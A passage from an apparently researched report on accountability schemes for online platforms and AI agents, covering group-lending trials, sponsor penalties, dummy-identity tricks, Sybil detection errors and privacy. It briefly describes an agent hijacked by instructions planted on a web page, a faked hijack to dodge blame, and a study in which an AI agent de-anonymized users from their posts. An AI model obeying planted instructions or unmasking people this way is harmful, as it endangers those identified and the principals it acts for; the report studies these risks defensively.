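Ben prefers the risky project, although the safe one produces more on average ($135 versus $105). Suppose his neighbor Carla has the same loan and choice of projects, and each agrees to pay the bank $30 if their own project succeeds and the other's fails.

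Both safe: $36 − 0.9 × 0.1 × $30 = $33.30

Both risky: $39 − 0.6 × 0.4 × $30 = $31.80

If they decide together, they will now choose the safe project. Stiglitz proves a more general version, in which borrowers dislike risk and competition makes the bank pass on its savings. But the proof covers only small payments and assumes that neighbors learn what each other is doing without effort or expense, just by living nearby. Stiglitz also expects large groups to do worse, because each member would rather leave the watching to others.

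Shared liability can also backfire. *Group lending, repayment incentives and social collateral* (Besley and Coate, 1995) shows that successful members may repay for those who fail, but that a whole group may also default when some of its members would have repaid on their own. Suppose Ben and Carla each owe $100, and the chance to borrow again is worth $150 to Ben. On his own, he would pay. But if Carla has no money and Ben must pay $200 to keep his access to credit, he will pay nothing. If he had to cover only $40 of Carla's debt, he would pay $140, and the bank would lose $60 instead of $200. *Optimal (partial) group liability in microfinance lending* (Allen, 2016) uses a fuller model and similarly concludes that the best penalty is high enough to make members help each other but low enough that they don't default on purpose.

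The same limit applies to platforms. In Friedman and Resnick's terms, members will pay a penalty only if it is smaller than V_old − V_new + c, the cost of starting again under a new name. If that cost is $150, a sponsor will accept a $100 penalty for a bad invitee but abandon the account rather than pay $300.

### Lifting the penalty in the Philippines

*Group versus individual liability* (Giné and Karlan, 2014) reports the best field evidence, from two randomized trials at the Green Bank of Caraga. The bank lent to women who ran small businesses. They met weekly at local centers, in groups of five. If a borrower didn't repay, her group was liable first and then the whole center.

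The first trial covered all 169 of the bank's centers on the island of Leyte. Between August 2004 and May 2005, the bank removed group liability from 80 randomly chosen centers and kept it at the other 89. All the centers continued to hold weekly meetings. Researchers often saw groups clap when they heard about the change.

| Measure | Effect of removing group liability | Overall average |
|---|---|---|
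| Share of existing members' loans overdue at the end of the term | −0.1 percentage points (± 0.2) | 0.2% |
| New members per center every three months | +0.84 | 2.5 |
| Active accounts per center | +2.8 | 15.4 |
| Size of existing members' loans | −925 pesos | 6,844 pesos |

Default did not rise at the converted centers over nearly three years, even among women who joined after the change. These centers attracted about a third more new members, but total lending did not increase because loans were smaller. Good borrowers may have been staying away before the change, since women who joined the converted centers reported less difficulty making their payments than women who joined the others.

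Group liability made members watch each other. After the bank removed it, they knew less about who had missed payments and were worse at predicting who would. But the extra knowledge members had under group liability did not measurably reduce default.

Liability also affected whom members invited. Existing members of the converted centers knew their newcomers better than existing members of other centers knew theirs. Giné and Karlan suggest that before the conversion, women had avoided inviting close friends and relatives because they dreaded having to punish them. Supporters of invite trees want sponsors to bring in the people they know best, but liability may discourage sponsors from doing so.

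In the second trial, the bank randomly assigned 124 new villages to group liability, individual liability, or group liability for the first loan only. Repayment was about the same under all three, but the bank's staff were reluctant to lend without guarantors. They opened centers in 27 of the 43 group-liability villages, 23 of the 41 individual-liability villages, and 18 of the 40 first-loan-only villages. Only the difference between the group-liability and first-loan-only villages was statistically significant, and only weakly. A platform that drops sponsor penalties might likewise become stricter about whom it admits.

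These trials removed the financial penalty but kept much of the social pressure, because members still paid in front of one another. They are therefore closer to a comparison of public invite trees with and without penalties than to a test of having no tree. Defaults were also too rare for penalties to prevent many.

Studies elsewhere are harder to interpret. According to Giné and Karlan, a trial in Mongolia also found no difference in repayment, but its individual loans required collateral. In *Liability Structure in Small-Scale Finance*, Carpena, Cole and colleagues (2012) studied an Indian lender that switched from individual to group liability. Borrowers then missed fewer payments, but the lender had also changed the interest rate and installments. Another Indian case fits Besley and Coate's warning. After a fatwa against repaying microfinance loans, 80% of borrowing groups repaid either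 everything or nothing, compared with 20% of neighborhoods. Many borrowers apparently stopped repaying their own loans when too many of their partners did.

### Choosing well or supervising well

*Referrals* (Bryan, Karlan and Zinman, 2015) comes closer to sponsorship because it studies people who recommend a newcomer without sharing a loan. In the study, a South African lender gave 4,408 clients a card to pass to a friend. Half the clients could earn 100 rand, about $12, if the lender approved the friend for a loan. The others could earn it only if the friend repaid on time, so they had a reason to choose carefully.

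After approving a friend's loan, the lender phoned the client who had referred the friend. It unexpectedly offered half of the first group another 100 rand if the friend repaid. It unexpectedly paid half of the second group their bonus at once, which removed their reason to monitor the friend. The table shows the share of loans that the lender eventually wrote off.

| After approval | Client first promised a bonus for approval | Client first promised a bonus for repayment |
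|---|---|---|
| No further reward for repayment | 15.5% | 18.8% |
| Reward if the friend repays | 4.7% | 9.2% |

Across both groups, a reward for repayment after approval reduced write-offs by about ten percentage points. That is a large effect for a bonus worth about 3% of the average loan, and Bryan and colleagues attribute it to social pressure. Rewarding clients for choosing a reliable friend had no clear benefit, and the estimates suggest slightly worse results. With only 239 loans, though, the trial may have been too small to detect a useful improvement in selection.

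About one in ten of the South African clients referred somebody, regardless of which bonus the lender had promised. So tying the bonus to the friend's repayment did not discourage referrals, whereas liability in the Philippines seems to have kept new members away. This may be because the South African clients lost only a possible bonus if their friend defaulted. Clients whose bonus depended on repayment also referred fewer relatives and more coworkers and fellow churchgoers, which resembles the pattern in the Philippines.

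For invite trees, this evidence favors telling sponsors when an invitee gets into trouble and rewarding them for helping to fix it. It gives less support to the idea that the threat of a penalty makes people better judges of character. However, none of the trials involved online accounts, and a missed payment is much easier to establish than misconduct on a platform.

### Watching a neighbor and watching software

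Riverside knows Ana, hears about problems and can put pressure on her, much as a South African client can with a friend. Ana can't monitor A as closely. If A's subagents take 5,000 actions a day and she spends ten seconds checking each one, she will need almost 14 hours. If she checks 100 at random instead, she has a 98% chance of missing a single harmful action. Stiglitz's assumption that monitoring takes no time or effort doesn't hold here.

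But Ana has powers over A that Ben lacks over Carla. She can test it on practice tasks, restrict what it can access, require her approval before it publishes anything, and shut it down. A penalty could still change what she does, mostly by making her set A up more carefully. A penalty that only pushed her to read more logs would work badly.

### Two dummies between Ana and A

The borrowers in these trials were real people whom the lender could identify. On a platform, a sponsor may be able to avoid a penalty by inventing other sponsors. Suppose a platform enters agents in its invite tree, and each bad act costs the direct sponsor $100, the next sponsor up $50, and so on. A sponsor d steps above the offender then pays:

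$100 / 2^(d − 1)

If Ana sponsors A directly, d is 1 and she pays $100. Now suppose she creates two dummy identities, D1 and D2, and puts them in between:

Ana → D1 → D2 → A

Ana is now three steps above A, so she pays $100 / 4 = $25. D2 owes $100 and D1 owes $50, but both are empty accounts that she can abandon. Riverside, Ana's sponsor, now owes $12.50 instead of $50, so it has less reason to ask what she is doing.

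The trick no longer saves Ana money if the platform can collect at least $50 from every account, for example from a deposit. With one dummy, she would then lose $50 in her own name and $50 through the dummy, the same $100 as before. With more dummies, she would lose at least as much.

Another solution is to stop the blame from fading, so that every sponsor up to the founder pays the full $100. Dummies are then useless to Ana, but the founder answers for everyone. Suppose each member invites five others and the tree has nine levels below the founder, for a total of 2,441,405 members. If one member in 1,000 incurs a penalty each year, the founder owes on average:

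2,441,405 × 0.001 × $100 ≈ $244,000

Halving the blame at each step reduces this bill to about $1,270, but it still grows with the tree. Each level has five times as many members as the one above, and the founder pays half as much for each of them, so each new level adds 2.5 times as much as the last. The founder's share would have to shrink by more than a factor of five at each step to keep the bill from growing without limit. Reducing blame that quickly would protect founders of fast-growing trees, but it would also help people who use dummies, because a single dummy would cut Ana's penalty by more than 80%.

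### Rewards that fake recruits cannot increase

Research on reward trees deals with a similar trick. A reward tree pays people both for their own work and for the work of those they recruit. Zhao, Ma and Ji note in *Generalized Lottery Trees* (2018) that a team from MIT used one to win a contest to find red balloons, but that its scheme was open to Sybil attacks. For example, suppose a project pays $2,000 for finding a balloon and $1,000 to whoever recruited the finder. A finder who recruits a fake account and reports the balloon through it collects $3,000.

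Zhao and colleagues call a Sybil attack unprofitable if a participant who splits into several identities, without doing any more work, cannot expect a larger total reward. One rule that meets this condition, called Pachira, holds a lottery for a single prize. It sets each person's chance of winning as follows:

chance = π(work of the person's whole branch) − Σ π(work of each direct recruit's branch)

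Work is a share of the total, and π is a function that rises more and more steeply, such as π(x) = 0.5x + 0.5x². Suppose Ana has done 20% of the work.

| Ana's arrangement | Ana's total chance of winning |
|---|---|
| One account, no recruits | 12% |
| Two accounts with 10% each, one recruited by the other | 6.5% + 5.5% = 12% |
| Two accounts with 10% each, side by side | 5.5% + 5.5% = 11% |
| One account, and a real recruit who does another 20% | 28% − 12% = 16% |

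Ana gains nothing by splitting, but she does gain by recruiting a real worker. However, when she works alone, she has done 20% of the work for a 12% chance of winning, so the rule does not pay in proportion to work. It also cannot offer a fixed fee for each recruit, because fake recruits would earn it too. The original rule might not pay out the whole prize, but Zhao and colleagues correct this by rescaling the chances.

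Pachira does not work for dividing up penalties. If the percentages above were shares of a fine, Ana would save money by running two accounts. A function that flattened out instead of steepening would prevent this, but then having bad invitees would lower a sponsor's fine. Collecting the fine is an even bigger problem, because Ana will abandon a fake account to avoid a fine, even though she would use it to claim a prize. To enforce penalties, the platform therefore needs either something it can take from every identity or a reliable way to find the person behind each one.

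*Bottom-up Trust Registry in Self Sovereign Identity* (Eer, Diaz and Kohlweiss, 2022) proposes a design of this kind for organizations that issue digital credentials. Each issuer deposits a stake and gives the issuers it trusts a score between 0 and 1. If the registry's maintainers vote that an issuer acted maliciously, it loses its stake, and each issuer that directly trusted it loses the same amount multiplied by the score it gave. With a stake of $1,000, a sponsor that gave a score of 0.3 would lose $300.

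Sponsors can decide how much to risk, and they earn part of the fee when somebody relies on their recommendation. A dummy sponsor that gave the same score wouldn't save its owner money, because it would lose just as much from its own stake. Eer and colleagues built a prototype but did not test whether sponsors would become more careful.

### Full, capped and fading penalties

The table compares four rules for a $100 penalty in the tree described above, assuming that dummies have nothing to lose.

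| Rule | Ana's penalty without dummies | Ana's penalty with two dummies | Founder's average yearly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sponsor up the tree pays in full | $100 | $100 | About $244,000 |
| Each sponsor pays half as much as the one below | $100 | $25 | About $1,270 |
| Only the direct sponsor pays | $100 | $0 | $0.50 |
| Every sponsor pays in full, up to $200 a year | $100 | $100 | About $200 |

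A yearly cap seems like a good compromise and fits Allen's argument for partial liability, but the platform should suspend a sponsor's invitations when they reach it. Without the suspension, a founder would reach the cap every year whatever they did, so the penalty would become a kind of membership fee. A sponsor who had already paid $200 would have no further reason to be careful, and Mallory could bring in 100 spam accounts for $2 each.

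It could also charge the direct sponsor first and pass only the unpaid part up the chain. D2 and D1 have nothing, so Ana would pay the full $100. Riverside would pay only if Ana couldn't, and the founder would rarely pay anything. But an honest member who sponsored Mallory could end up paying for a whole chain of dummies, so this rule also needs a cap.

### Vouching for a person and launching an agent

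A capped penalty makes sense for vouching. It should be small enough that people will still invite those they trust, and smaller if the sponsor responds quickly to a warning. The South African results suggest that sponsors can do the most good by following up after a warning.

Launching an agent calls for a different rule, under which the principal should pay the full penalty however many subagents lie in between. A subagent can start another in an instant, so if the penalty shrank with each launch, Ana could reduce hers by adding pointless layers. Seven extra layers would cut a $100 penalty to less than $1. Collecting a large penalty would still require a deposit, insurance or a court.

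Suppose A2 causes $5,000 of harm, and the platform caps the penalty for vouching at $200. If Ana launched A for herself, she owes $5,000 and Riverside, as her sponsor, owes at most $200. If she launched it as part of her job, Riverside owes the full $5,000. So Riverside would have a strong reason to say that Ana was acting on her own, and the platform would need a delegation signed before the harm to settle whether she was.

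## What mistakes cost honest people

When Riverside and Ana argue over who owes $5,000, at least one of them launched the agent that did the harm. Other penalties fall on people who did nothing wrong. Supporters of these schemes accept some mistakes in order to keep attackers out. Critics reply that the mistakes mostly affect people with few connections, who may also find it hardest to get them corrected.

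A false positive is an honest person, organization or agent that a platform wrongly refuses, penalizes or cuts off. Each type of scheme tends to produce its own kind:

| Error | Example | Where it is most likely |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a newcomer who knows no member | A student wants to fix a bug but has no sponsor | Invite trees |
| Flagging a poorly connected honest member | A member's few friends all live in one remote town | Trust propagation |
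| Penalizing a sponsor who took care | Riverside loses standing because the platform wrongly flagged Ana | Sponsor penalties |
| Blaming a principal whose agent was hijacked or impersonated | A thief uses Riverside's key to publish an accusation | Signed delegation and liability |

### Most of the people flagged are honest

Suppose a platform has one million identities, and 1% of them are Sybils. A test catches 95% of the Sybils and wrongly flags 2% of the honest members.

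Sybils flagged: 10,000 × 0.95 = 9,500

Honest members flagged: 990,000 × 0.02 = 19,800

Honest share of everyone flagged: 19,800 / (19,800 + 9,500) ≈ 68%

About two in three of those flagged are honest, because honest members outnumber Sybils by 99 to 1. An error rate of 2% may also be optimistic. *iPersea* (2014) describes simulations in which a Sybil detector for a peer-to-peer network wrongly flagged roughly 5% to 9% of honest members when there were as many attack edges as honest members. At 5%, the test in this example would flag 49,500 honest people.

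Now suppose the platform also penalizes the sponsor of everyone it flags. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that every sponsor has invited five people, that honest members sponsored only honest members and Sybils only Sybils, and that the test's mistakes fall at random. There are then 198,000 honest sponsors, and each has this chance of seeing the test flag at least one of their invitees:

1 − 0.98⁵ ≈ 9.6%

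That comes to about 19,000 honest sponsors. The test had already flagged about 400 of them, so the rule adds 18,600.

| | Honest people | Sybils | Honest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the test | 19,800 | 9,500 | 68% |
| Added by penalizing sponsors | About 18,600 | About 100 | 99% |
| Total | About 38,400 | About 9,600 | 80% |

The rule nearly doubles the number of honest people penalized but catches only about 100 more Sybils. If each of the added sponsors paid $100, together they would lose almost $1.9 million for mistakes they could not have prevented.

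Waiting until the test has flagged two of a sponsor's invitees would reduce the 18,600 to about 750 and still catch nearly all of the extra Sybils. But that works only if the mistakes are random. If the test is inaccurate for a whole community, an honest sponsor there may have four of five invitees flagged at once.

### The real people in Tuenti's ranking

SybilRank did much better than this imaginary test, at least at the very bottom of its ranking. At Tuenti, Cao and colleagues found that about 90% of the 200,000 accounts it ranked as most suspicious warranted suspension. When staff inspected accounts that users had reported, only about 5% were fake. (Some of the other 95% may still have broken the rules, since real people do that too.)

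The remaining 10% of the 200,000 accounts, about 20,000, belong to real people. Staff estimated this by checking 100 random accounts in each band of 50,000. Nearly all the accounts in the lowest band were fake, so the real people must be in the next three bands, where they make up about 13%. Because the samples were so small, the number of real people could plausibly be anywhere from 14,000 to 26,000. Above the lowest 200,000, the share of fakes dropped abruptly to about 50%, where an automatic ban would remove one real person for every fake, and then to about 10%.

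Cao and colleagues therefore wanted people to inspect accounts before suspending them, and noted that real users react very badly to wrongful suspension. They estimated that staff could check the 200,000 accounts in about 570 hours, whereas finding as many fakes through user reports would take 10,300 hours. Both figures imply about ten seconds per account. A reviewer can probably spot a crude spam profile in that time, but may misjudge an honest person who uses the site in an unusual way.

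Later results from the same network suggest that the 90% figure doesn't always hold. Boshmaf (2016) reports that another method, Íntegro, achieved up to ten times SybilRank's precision at Tuenti. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are fake. It can't exceed 100%, so SybilRank's precision must have been about 10% or less in at least part of that comparison.

### Honest communities that look like Sybils

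*An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compares four methods, including SybilGuard, SybilLimit and SumUp. It finds that all four work in much the same way, by ranking the community around a trusted member above everyone else.

One of the artificial networks had two honest communities of 256 people each, with few links between them. The four rankings agreed most closely on who belonged in the top 256, and these were mostly people from the trusted member's own community. A platform that accepted only those people would reject nearly everyone in the other honest community.

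In another test, they attached 256 Sybils to 512 honest people with 40 randomly placed links. They then rearranged the links among the honest people, without changing how many each person had, until only five links joined two halves of the honest group. The methods then did little better than guessing. This is unsurprising, because the Sybils had about 20 links to the trusted member's half, while the other honest half had only five.

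Viswanath and colleagues also found that, across eight real networks, the methods were less accurate the more sharply a network divided into communities (a correlation of −0.81). Eight networks of very different sizes would be weak evidence alone, but the artificial networks showed the same pattern and differed only in how their links were arranged.

These experiments concern the shape of networks, so they don't identify the people most at risk. Newcomers are certainly among them. At Tuenti, Cao and colleagues postponed judging very recent users because even real ones had few links. They also left out about 75,000 accounts that trust from the seeds could not reach because they had no path to the main network. Others likely at risk include speakers of a minority language, people in places where few others use the platform, and people who keep few contacts online for their own safety. A small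 firm that trades only with its neighbors could look similarly isolated in a network of payments.

Placing seeds in every community would help, but Tuenti had 595 communities. Staff checked roughly 100 accounts, which at four per community was enough for only the 25 largest, so most of the small communities apparently had no seed.

### Group suspicion in Salmon

Salmon is a system that helps people in censored countries reach the open internet through secret servers run by volunteers. Anyone who learns a server's address can use it, but the censor's agents also sign up, learn addresses and block them. Douglas, Rorshach and colleagues (2016), in *Salmon*, assign up to ten users to each server. If the censor blocks it, Salmon assumes that one of those users leaked the address but cannot tell which one, so it suspects them all equally. After k blocked servers, each shared by n users, a user's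 suspicion is:

1 − (1 − 1/n)ᵏ

Salmon permanently bans anyone whose suspicion exceeds one third. In groups of ten, each user's suspicion is 27% after three blocked servers and 34% after four, so the fourth leads to a ban. In a group of two, a single blocked server raises both users' suspicion to 50%, and Salmon bans the innocent user along with the agent.

A calculation shows the tradeoff this rule makes between banning innocent users and having servers blocked. Suppose Salmon randomly divides 9,500 honest users and 500 agents into groups of ten. All the agents block their servers at the same time, Salmon randomly assigns everyone affected to new groups, and the agents block their servers again. Salmon has plenty of spare servers and eventually bans all 500 agents.

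| Blocked servers that lead to a ban | Honest users banned | Servers blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 3,500 | About 400 |
| 2 | About 2,450 | About 700 |
| 3 | About 2,000 | About 950 |
| 4 | About 1,700 | About 1,170 |

Giving users more chances saves more honest ones, but each extra chance saves fewer than the last. People in groups without an agent stay in them, so agents' share of those who need a new group rises from 5% in the first round to 20% in the fourth.

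Salmon reduces this problem by keeping newcomers away from long-standing users and grouping users with the friends who recommended them, so that an agent's friends bear more of the harm than strangers do. In one set of simulations without this grouping, the largest attacks cut off over 95% of users. But someone who recommends an agent by mistake is likely to share servers with it, and may collect strikes as a result.

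Douglas and colleagues also simulated an attack on 10,000 users, 5% of them agents, with ten users for every server. Salmon left 22% of users without a server, compared with 69% for an earlier system called rBridge. Those figures include both innocent people who were banned and people whom Salmon had not banned but could not give another server because it had no spares.

The simulation assumes that a server is blocked only when an agent has leaked its address. Douglas and colleagues accept that if Salmon sometimes records an ordinary fault as blocking, it will eventually ban every honest user. This would take about eight years at one false strike every two years. In *Plans for BridgeDB's future*, Dingledine (2020), of the anonymity network Tor, worried about many mistakes happening at once. If Iran allowed only approved types of traffic for a day, Salmon would count the blocking against every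 user of every server. Dingledine suggested gradually removing old strikes, but asked whether this would help the censor more than the users. If Salmon removed one strike a year, a patient agent could block one server every year without being banned.

### Denunciations that spread

A mistaken ban does more damage when other platforms copy it, and software projects can copy bans by sharing their Vouch lists. According to Hashimoto's release notes, a project can use a list kept elsewhere, so one file can cover a whole organization.

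Suppose 20 projects pool their lists, and each has a 0.5% chance of wrongly denouncing a particular contributor. If one denunciation is enough to exclude that person everywhere, the chance of wrongful exclusion is:

1 − 0.995²⁰ ≈ 9.5%

Requiring two denunciations would lower it to about 0.45%, but only if the projects judge independently. If one project copies another's entry, both denunciations may come from the same mistake.

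Projects also differ in their rules on AI. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (2026) reports that some require contributors to disclose AI use, while others forbid using AI. A contributor who openly uses AI might therefore be welcome in one project and denounced in another, and on a pooled list that doesn't record the reason, that person would look the same as a spammer.

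Pooled approvals can also disadvantage people in small communities. One developer built an index that collects Vouch files from across GitHub and gives more weight to approvals from popular projects (rosslazer, in *A reputation index from mitchellh's Vouch trust files*). A commenter objected that a small contribution to a large project would count for more than work on a smaller one, and that anyone could create many projects to approve themselves.

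A group of people may also denounce somebody out of malice. Cao and Yang designed SybilFence to accept a complaint only from someone who has received an unwanted request or message from the accused. A pooled list could similarly ignore denunciations from projects the person never submitted anything to. That would stop strangers from ganging up on someone, but it wouldn't show whether the remaining complaints were fair.

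### Hijacked agents and blameless principals

Tracing can also lead to the wrong culprit. Suppose a website receives a false accusation that seems to come from A2, acting for Riverside. Riverside may be innocent for any of several reasons, and the right response depends on which one applies.

| What happened | What the site can verify | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody used Riverside's name without its key | There is no valid signature | Riverside owes nothing |
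| A thief used Riverside's stolen key | The signature is valid, but Riverside never approved the act | What Riverside owes depends on how well it protected the key and how quickly it reported the theft |
| Instructions planted on a web page hijacked A | The signatures and launch record are genuine | Riverside compensates the victim but keeps its standing if it took reasonable care |

The last response is to separate compensation from punishment. Riverside chose to let A read unknown web pages and publish text, and the victim had no say in this, so it is fair for Riverside or its insurer to pay. But banning a careful firm would not remove a bad actor or teach the firm much. Riverside's sponsor, Northgate, deserves even less blame.

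This leniency is easy to abuse, because anyone can claim "my agent was hijacked." Mallory could plant the instructions on his own web page and then send his agent to read it. Riverside should therefore have to show what A read and what limits Riverside had set, preferably with records that another company has also signed. Small firms may struggle to keep such records and could be blamed for attacks that a larger company could explain.

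Sometimes a platform needs to limit an innocent party. *Troll Patrol* (Vecna and Goldberg, 2026) describes a system for reporting blocked servers like Salmon's, where false reports might reveal other servers to the censor. Vecna and Goldberg recognize that a user's device may misbehave without the user's knowledge, or that a local firewall may cause an honest mistake, but their system can still ignore future reports from someone who has made too many inaccurate ones. Similarly, an agent that attackers have hijacked three times could lose its permission to publish until Riverside fixes it, without anyone concluding that Riverside meant harm.

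### Appeals, limits and extra sponsors

Appeals can correct mistakes, but they take a lot of work. If a careful review takes ten minutes, reviewing appeals from all 38,400 honest people penalized in the earlier example would take 6,400 hours, about 11 times as long as Tuenti's staff needed for 200,000 quick checks. If half of those people gave up without appealing, 19,200 would remain penalized even if the reviewers never made a mistake. Attackers can appeal too, and an agent can write thousands of plausible appeals for them. If all 9,600 Sybils appealed and reviewers accepted one in ten, 960 would return.

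To appeal, people also need to know what happened and have evidence. During the research for *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, maintainers or contributors deleted seven of the proposals before the researchers could examine them. Some penalties are hidden from the people they affect, so those people can't contest them. *Setting the Record Straighter on Shadow Banning* examined more than 2.5 million Twitter profiles and found that hidden limits on visibility were concentrated among users who interacted with one another, a pattern that random software faults were unlikely to explain. Users may have been limited because of whom they interacted with, or because they and their friends broke the same rules.

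Milder limits make each mistake less harmful. GitHub lets projects cap how many proposed changes a user can have open at once, so maintainers don't have to decide who is honest. *Systems Applications of Social Networks* (2017) describes a similar approach, called Sybil tolerance, that limits what an attacker can gain from extra identities without trying to label each one. But a cap on each account does little against someone with a hundred accounts, and a cap based on links to other users restricts poorly connected people most.

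SybilFence illustrates the problem. It reduces the weight of a member's links after others reject their friend requests:

weight = (links − α × rejections) / links

The weight cannot fall below zero, and α sets how severe the penalty is. In Cao and Yang's simulation, results improved until α reached about 3. At that setting, a member with 40 links and two rejections keeps 85% of their weight, while a newcomer with five links and two rejections loses all of it. The simulation assumed that people rejected only 1% of honest members' requests, which seems optimistic for newcomers.

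Having several sponsors protects a member when one sponsor turns out to be a spammer. If Ana has three sponsors and the platform bans one, it can remove that link and let her stay because she still has the other two. But Mallory gets the same protection if he buys three invitations or has three dummy accounts sponsor a fourth. And if the platform requires three sponsors instead of just allowing them, it shuts out honest people who know only one member.

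### A way in for strangers

None of these remedies helps someone who is never allowed to contribute. *Open Source Stewardship Communities* (2026) describes software projects that now reject all code from outsiders, whether a person or an AI wrote it, while their own maintainers use AI extensively. In many projects, users have traditionally become contributors and then maintainers, so the article raises the question of whether these communities can still renew themselves. Every honest outsider is a false positive under such a ban, and the project may not notice the loss of these contributors for years.

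*AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026) proposes asking newcomers for small signs of real engagement before maintainers review their work. It also suggests tools to help maintainers see whether contributors can explain their changes and respond to criticism. This is kinder than requiring a sponsor, but it works only while agents are worse at such conversations than nervous beginners. The spam applications to Kingsbury's Mastodon server suggest that beginners may not keep this advantage.

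Salmon also lets strangers join without a recommendation if they have a Facebook account created before 2015, but they start at the lowest trust level. They need at least 126 days to reach the highest level, compared with 64 for someone whom a top-level user recommended. Until then, they get slower servers and share them with the users most likely to be the censor's agents. People without an old Facebook account can't join this way, and the censor can use any old accounts it already controls. Douglas and colleagues would close this route if too many agents used it.

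A platform could instead reserve some places for strangers and fill them by lottery. But if 500 honest people and 9,500 fake applicants competed for 50 places, only two or three honest people would get in. Requiring a refundable deposit or a personhood credential would reduce the number of fakes, but would also keep out honest strangers who can't provide one.

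## Privacy and who can see who invited or launched whom

An honest newcomer may not want everyone to know who sponsored them. People who use agents may also object to a public list of what those agents do for them. Supporters of traceability reply that victims need somebody to hold responsible. The dispute is over how much a principal has to reveal, and to whom.

### What each record exposes

An invite tree shows that Riverside admitted Ana, so anyone who reads it can guess that she works there, much as a Lobsters moderator guessed "employer?" from that site's public tree. That may be harmless, but if her sponsor were a union organizer or a friend from an HIV support group, she could lose a job because of the entry.

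A trust graph exposes much more, because it contains most of Ana's colleagues, friends and customers. Kayes and Iamnitchi note in *A Survey on Privacy and Security in Online Social Networks* (2015) that an attacker can infer a person's sexual or political orientation from their associates, even if that person never mentions it. A graph built from payments would similarly let Riverside's competitors see who its suppliers are.

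A spawn tree shows what somebody is working on. Suppose A starts three subagents called ana/lisbon-rents, ana/lisbon-salaries and ana/portugal-tax. A competitor who saw only these names could conclude that Riverside plans to open an office in Lisbon.

Such records can be more intimate for private individuals. Flanagan imagines someone who asks an agent for a flight that suits a medical condition, stays within a budget and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. A list of the airline websites they visited would reveal only that they might be traveling, while the agent's instructions also reveal why, what they can afford and which decisions they were willing to delegate. Flanagan worries most about identifiers that would let separate services combine their data about the same person.

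Ordinary delegation chains have this problem too, since the credentials that South and colleagues propose carry information about the user as well as the agent. When A2 posts its notice, the website needs to verify only that A2 may post there. But the full chain also reveals that Ana can spend $5,000 and which two other websites A is using.

### Finding names from the shape of a graph

*De-anonymizing Social Networks* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2009) showed that the pattern of links in a social network can identify people without their names. A platform that shares a trust graph therefore can't protect its members well just by replacing their names with numbers.

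Their attack compares the anonymous graph with another network where the names are visible. It starts from a few people whom the attacker has already located in both. Suppose these are Ben, Carla and Dev. Member 17 in the anonymous graph has links to all three, and so does Ana in the public network. The attack scores each possible match by counting the known contacts they share and dividing by the square root of the candidate's number of links. If Ana has nine links and a celebrity who also knows all three has 400, their scores are:

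Ana: 3 / √9 = 1.00

Celebrity: 3 / √400 = 0.15

The division keeps popular people from matching everybody. The program accepts Ana only if her score stands out clearly from the rest and a reverse search, from Ana to the anonymous graph, also leads to member 17. It then adds Ana to the known contacts and uses her to identify others.

Narayanan and Shmatikov tried to identify the users of 224,000 Twitter accounts without names, using a public network of 3.3 million accounts on the photo-sharing site Flickr. By matching names and usernames, they had found about 27,000 people with accounts on both sites, and they gave the program 150 of them as starting points. It identified 30.8% of the known users correctly and 12.1% wrongly, and left 57% unidentified. These shares give more weight to people with many links. Fewer than 15% of these users' relationships appeared in both networks, so the attacker's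 information was far from complete.

In 41% of its mistakes, the program picked a direct contact of the right person, and a human investigator could probably have identified the right person from there. The attack needs enough starting points, however. In a separate test on pairs of graphs with over 100,000 members each, it usually died out with fewer than about 15 starting points and spread widely with more than about 45.

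A bare invite tree should resist this attack better than a trust graph. A tree with 20,000 members has 19,999 links, or about two per member, compared with 38 in the Twitter data. If Ben invited five people who have invited nobody, an attacker cannot tell the five apart from the tree's shape alone. But trees usually come with usernames, joining dates and posts, which give an attacker much more information.

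### Finding names from ordinary posts

Investigators could always identify some anonymous writers from details in their posts, but it took hours of skilled work. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, had an AI agent do it. They removed names, handles and other direct identifiers from summaries of posts by 338 users of the site Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn profiles. The agent then searched the web for each person, at a cost of $1 to $4 per search. It named 226 correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, and mostly gave no answer for the others.

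People who link to their LinkedIn profile aren't trying to hide, so 67% is probably too high for anonymous accounts in general. A harder test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists who had discussed their past research, though Lermen and colleagues could check these matches only by hand. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar advantage with film ratings that Netflix had once released without names. Where the attacker had the least information, AI agents identified 79.2% of people, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method.

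At these prices, trying to name everyone on a site with 20,000 accounts would cost $20,000 to $80,000, which many companies and any government could afford. A public invite tree would make this easier, because once the agent has named one member, it can look among that person's colleagues and friends for their sponsor and invitees.

Victims could use the same method to look for whoever launched an agent. But one in ten names in the Hacker News test was wrong, and a wrong name could start the sort of witch hunt that Shambaugh wanted to avoid. An accurate record that is hidden from most people would be safer.

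### How Lox hides who invited whom

Salmon, the anti-censorship system, records who recommended whom. Douglas and colleagues thought this a small risk because a government could learn more from social media. Tulloch and Goldberg (2023) reply in *Lox* that nobody can predict how a censor would use clear evidence that particular people had worked together to evade censorship. Their system, Lox, distributes unlisted servers called bridges for the anonymity network Tor, and it supports invitations without storing who invited whom.

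Each user's device holds a signed credential that records the user's trust level, the key to a small group of bridges, the number of invitations left and how often the censor has blocked the user's bridges. The user shows it with a zero-knowledge proof, which establishes that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose Ben invites Carla:

1. Ben proves to the Lox server that he has an invitation left and that his bridges still work. The server sees only a random serial number, which it has never seen before and now marks as used.
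2. The server signs a new credential for Ben, with one invitation fewer, and an invitation for his friend. It signs both without seeing the hidden contents. The invitation includes the key to Ben's bridges and his count of past blockages.
3. Ben gives the invitation to Carla, who has 15 days to use it.
4. Carla proves that she has a valid, unused invitation, and the server signs a credential for her.

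The server can detect that somebody has joined by invitation, but it can't link Carla's request to Ben's, or Ben's request to anything he did before.

Lox can still penalize Ben for inviting the wrong person, because Carla gets the same bridges as he does. If she works for the censor and the censor blocks those bridges, Ben loses them too. If he is at one of the top two trust levels, he can move to new bridges, but he drops two levels and his count of blockages rises by one. At a lower level, he usually has to start again. After four blockages, he can no longer move. Anyone he invites later inherits his count, so a censor can't reset its count by inviting itself.

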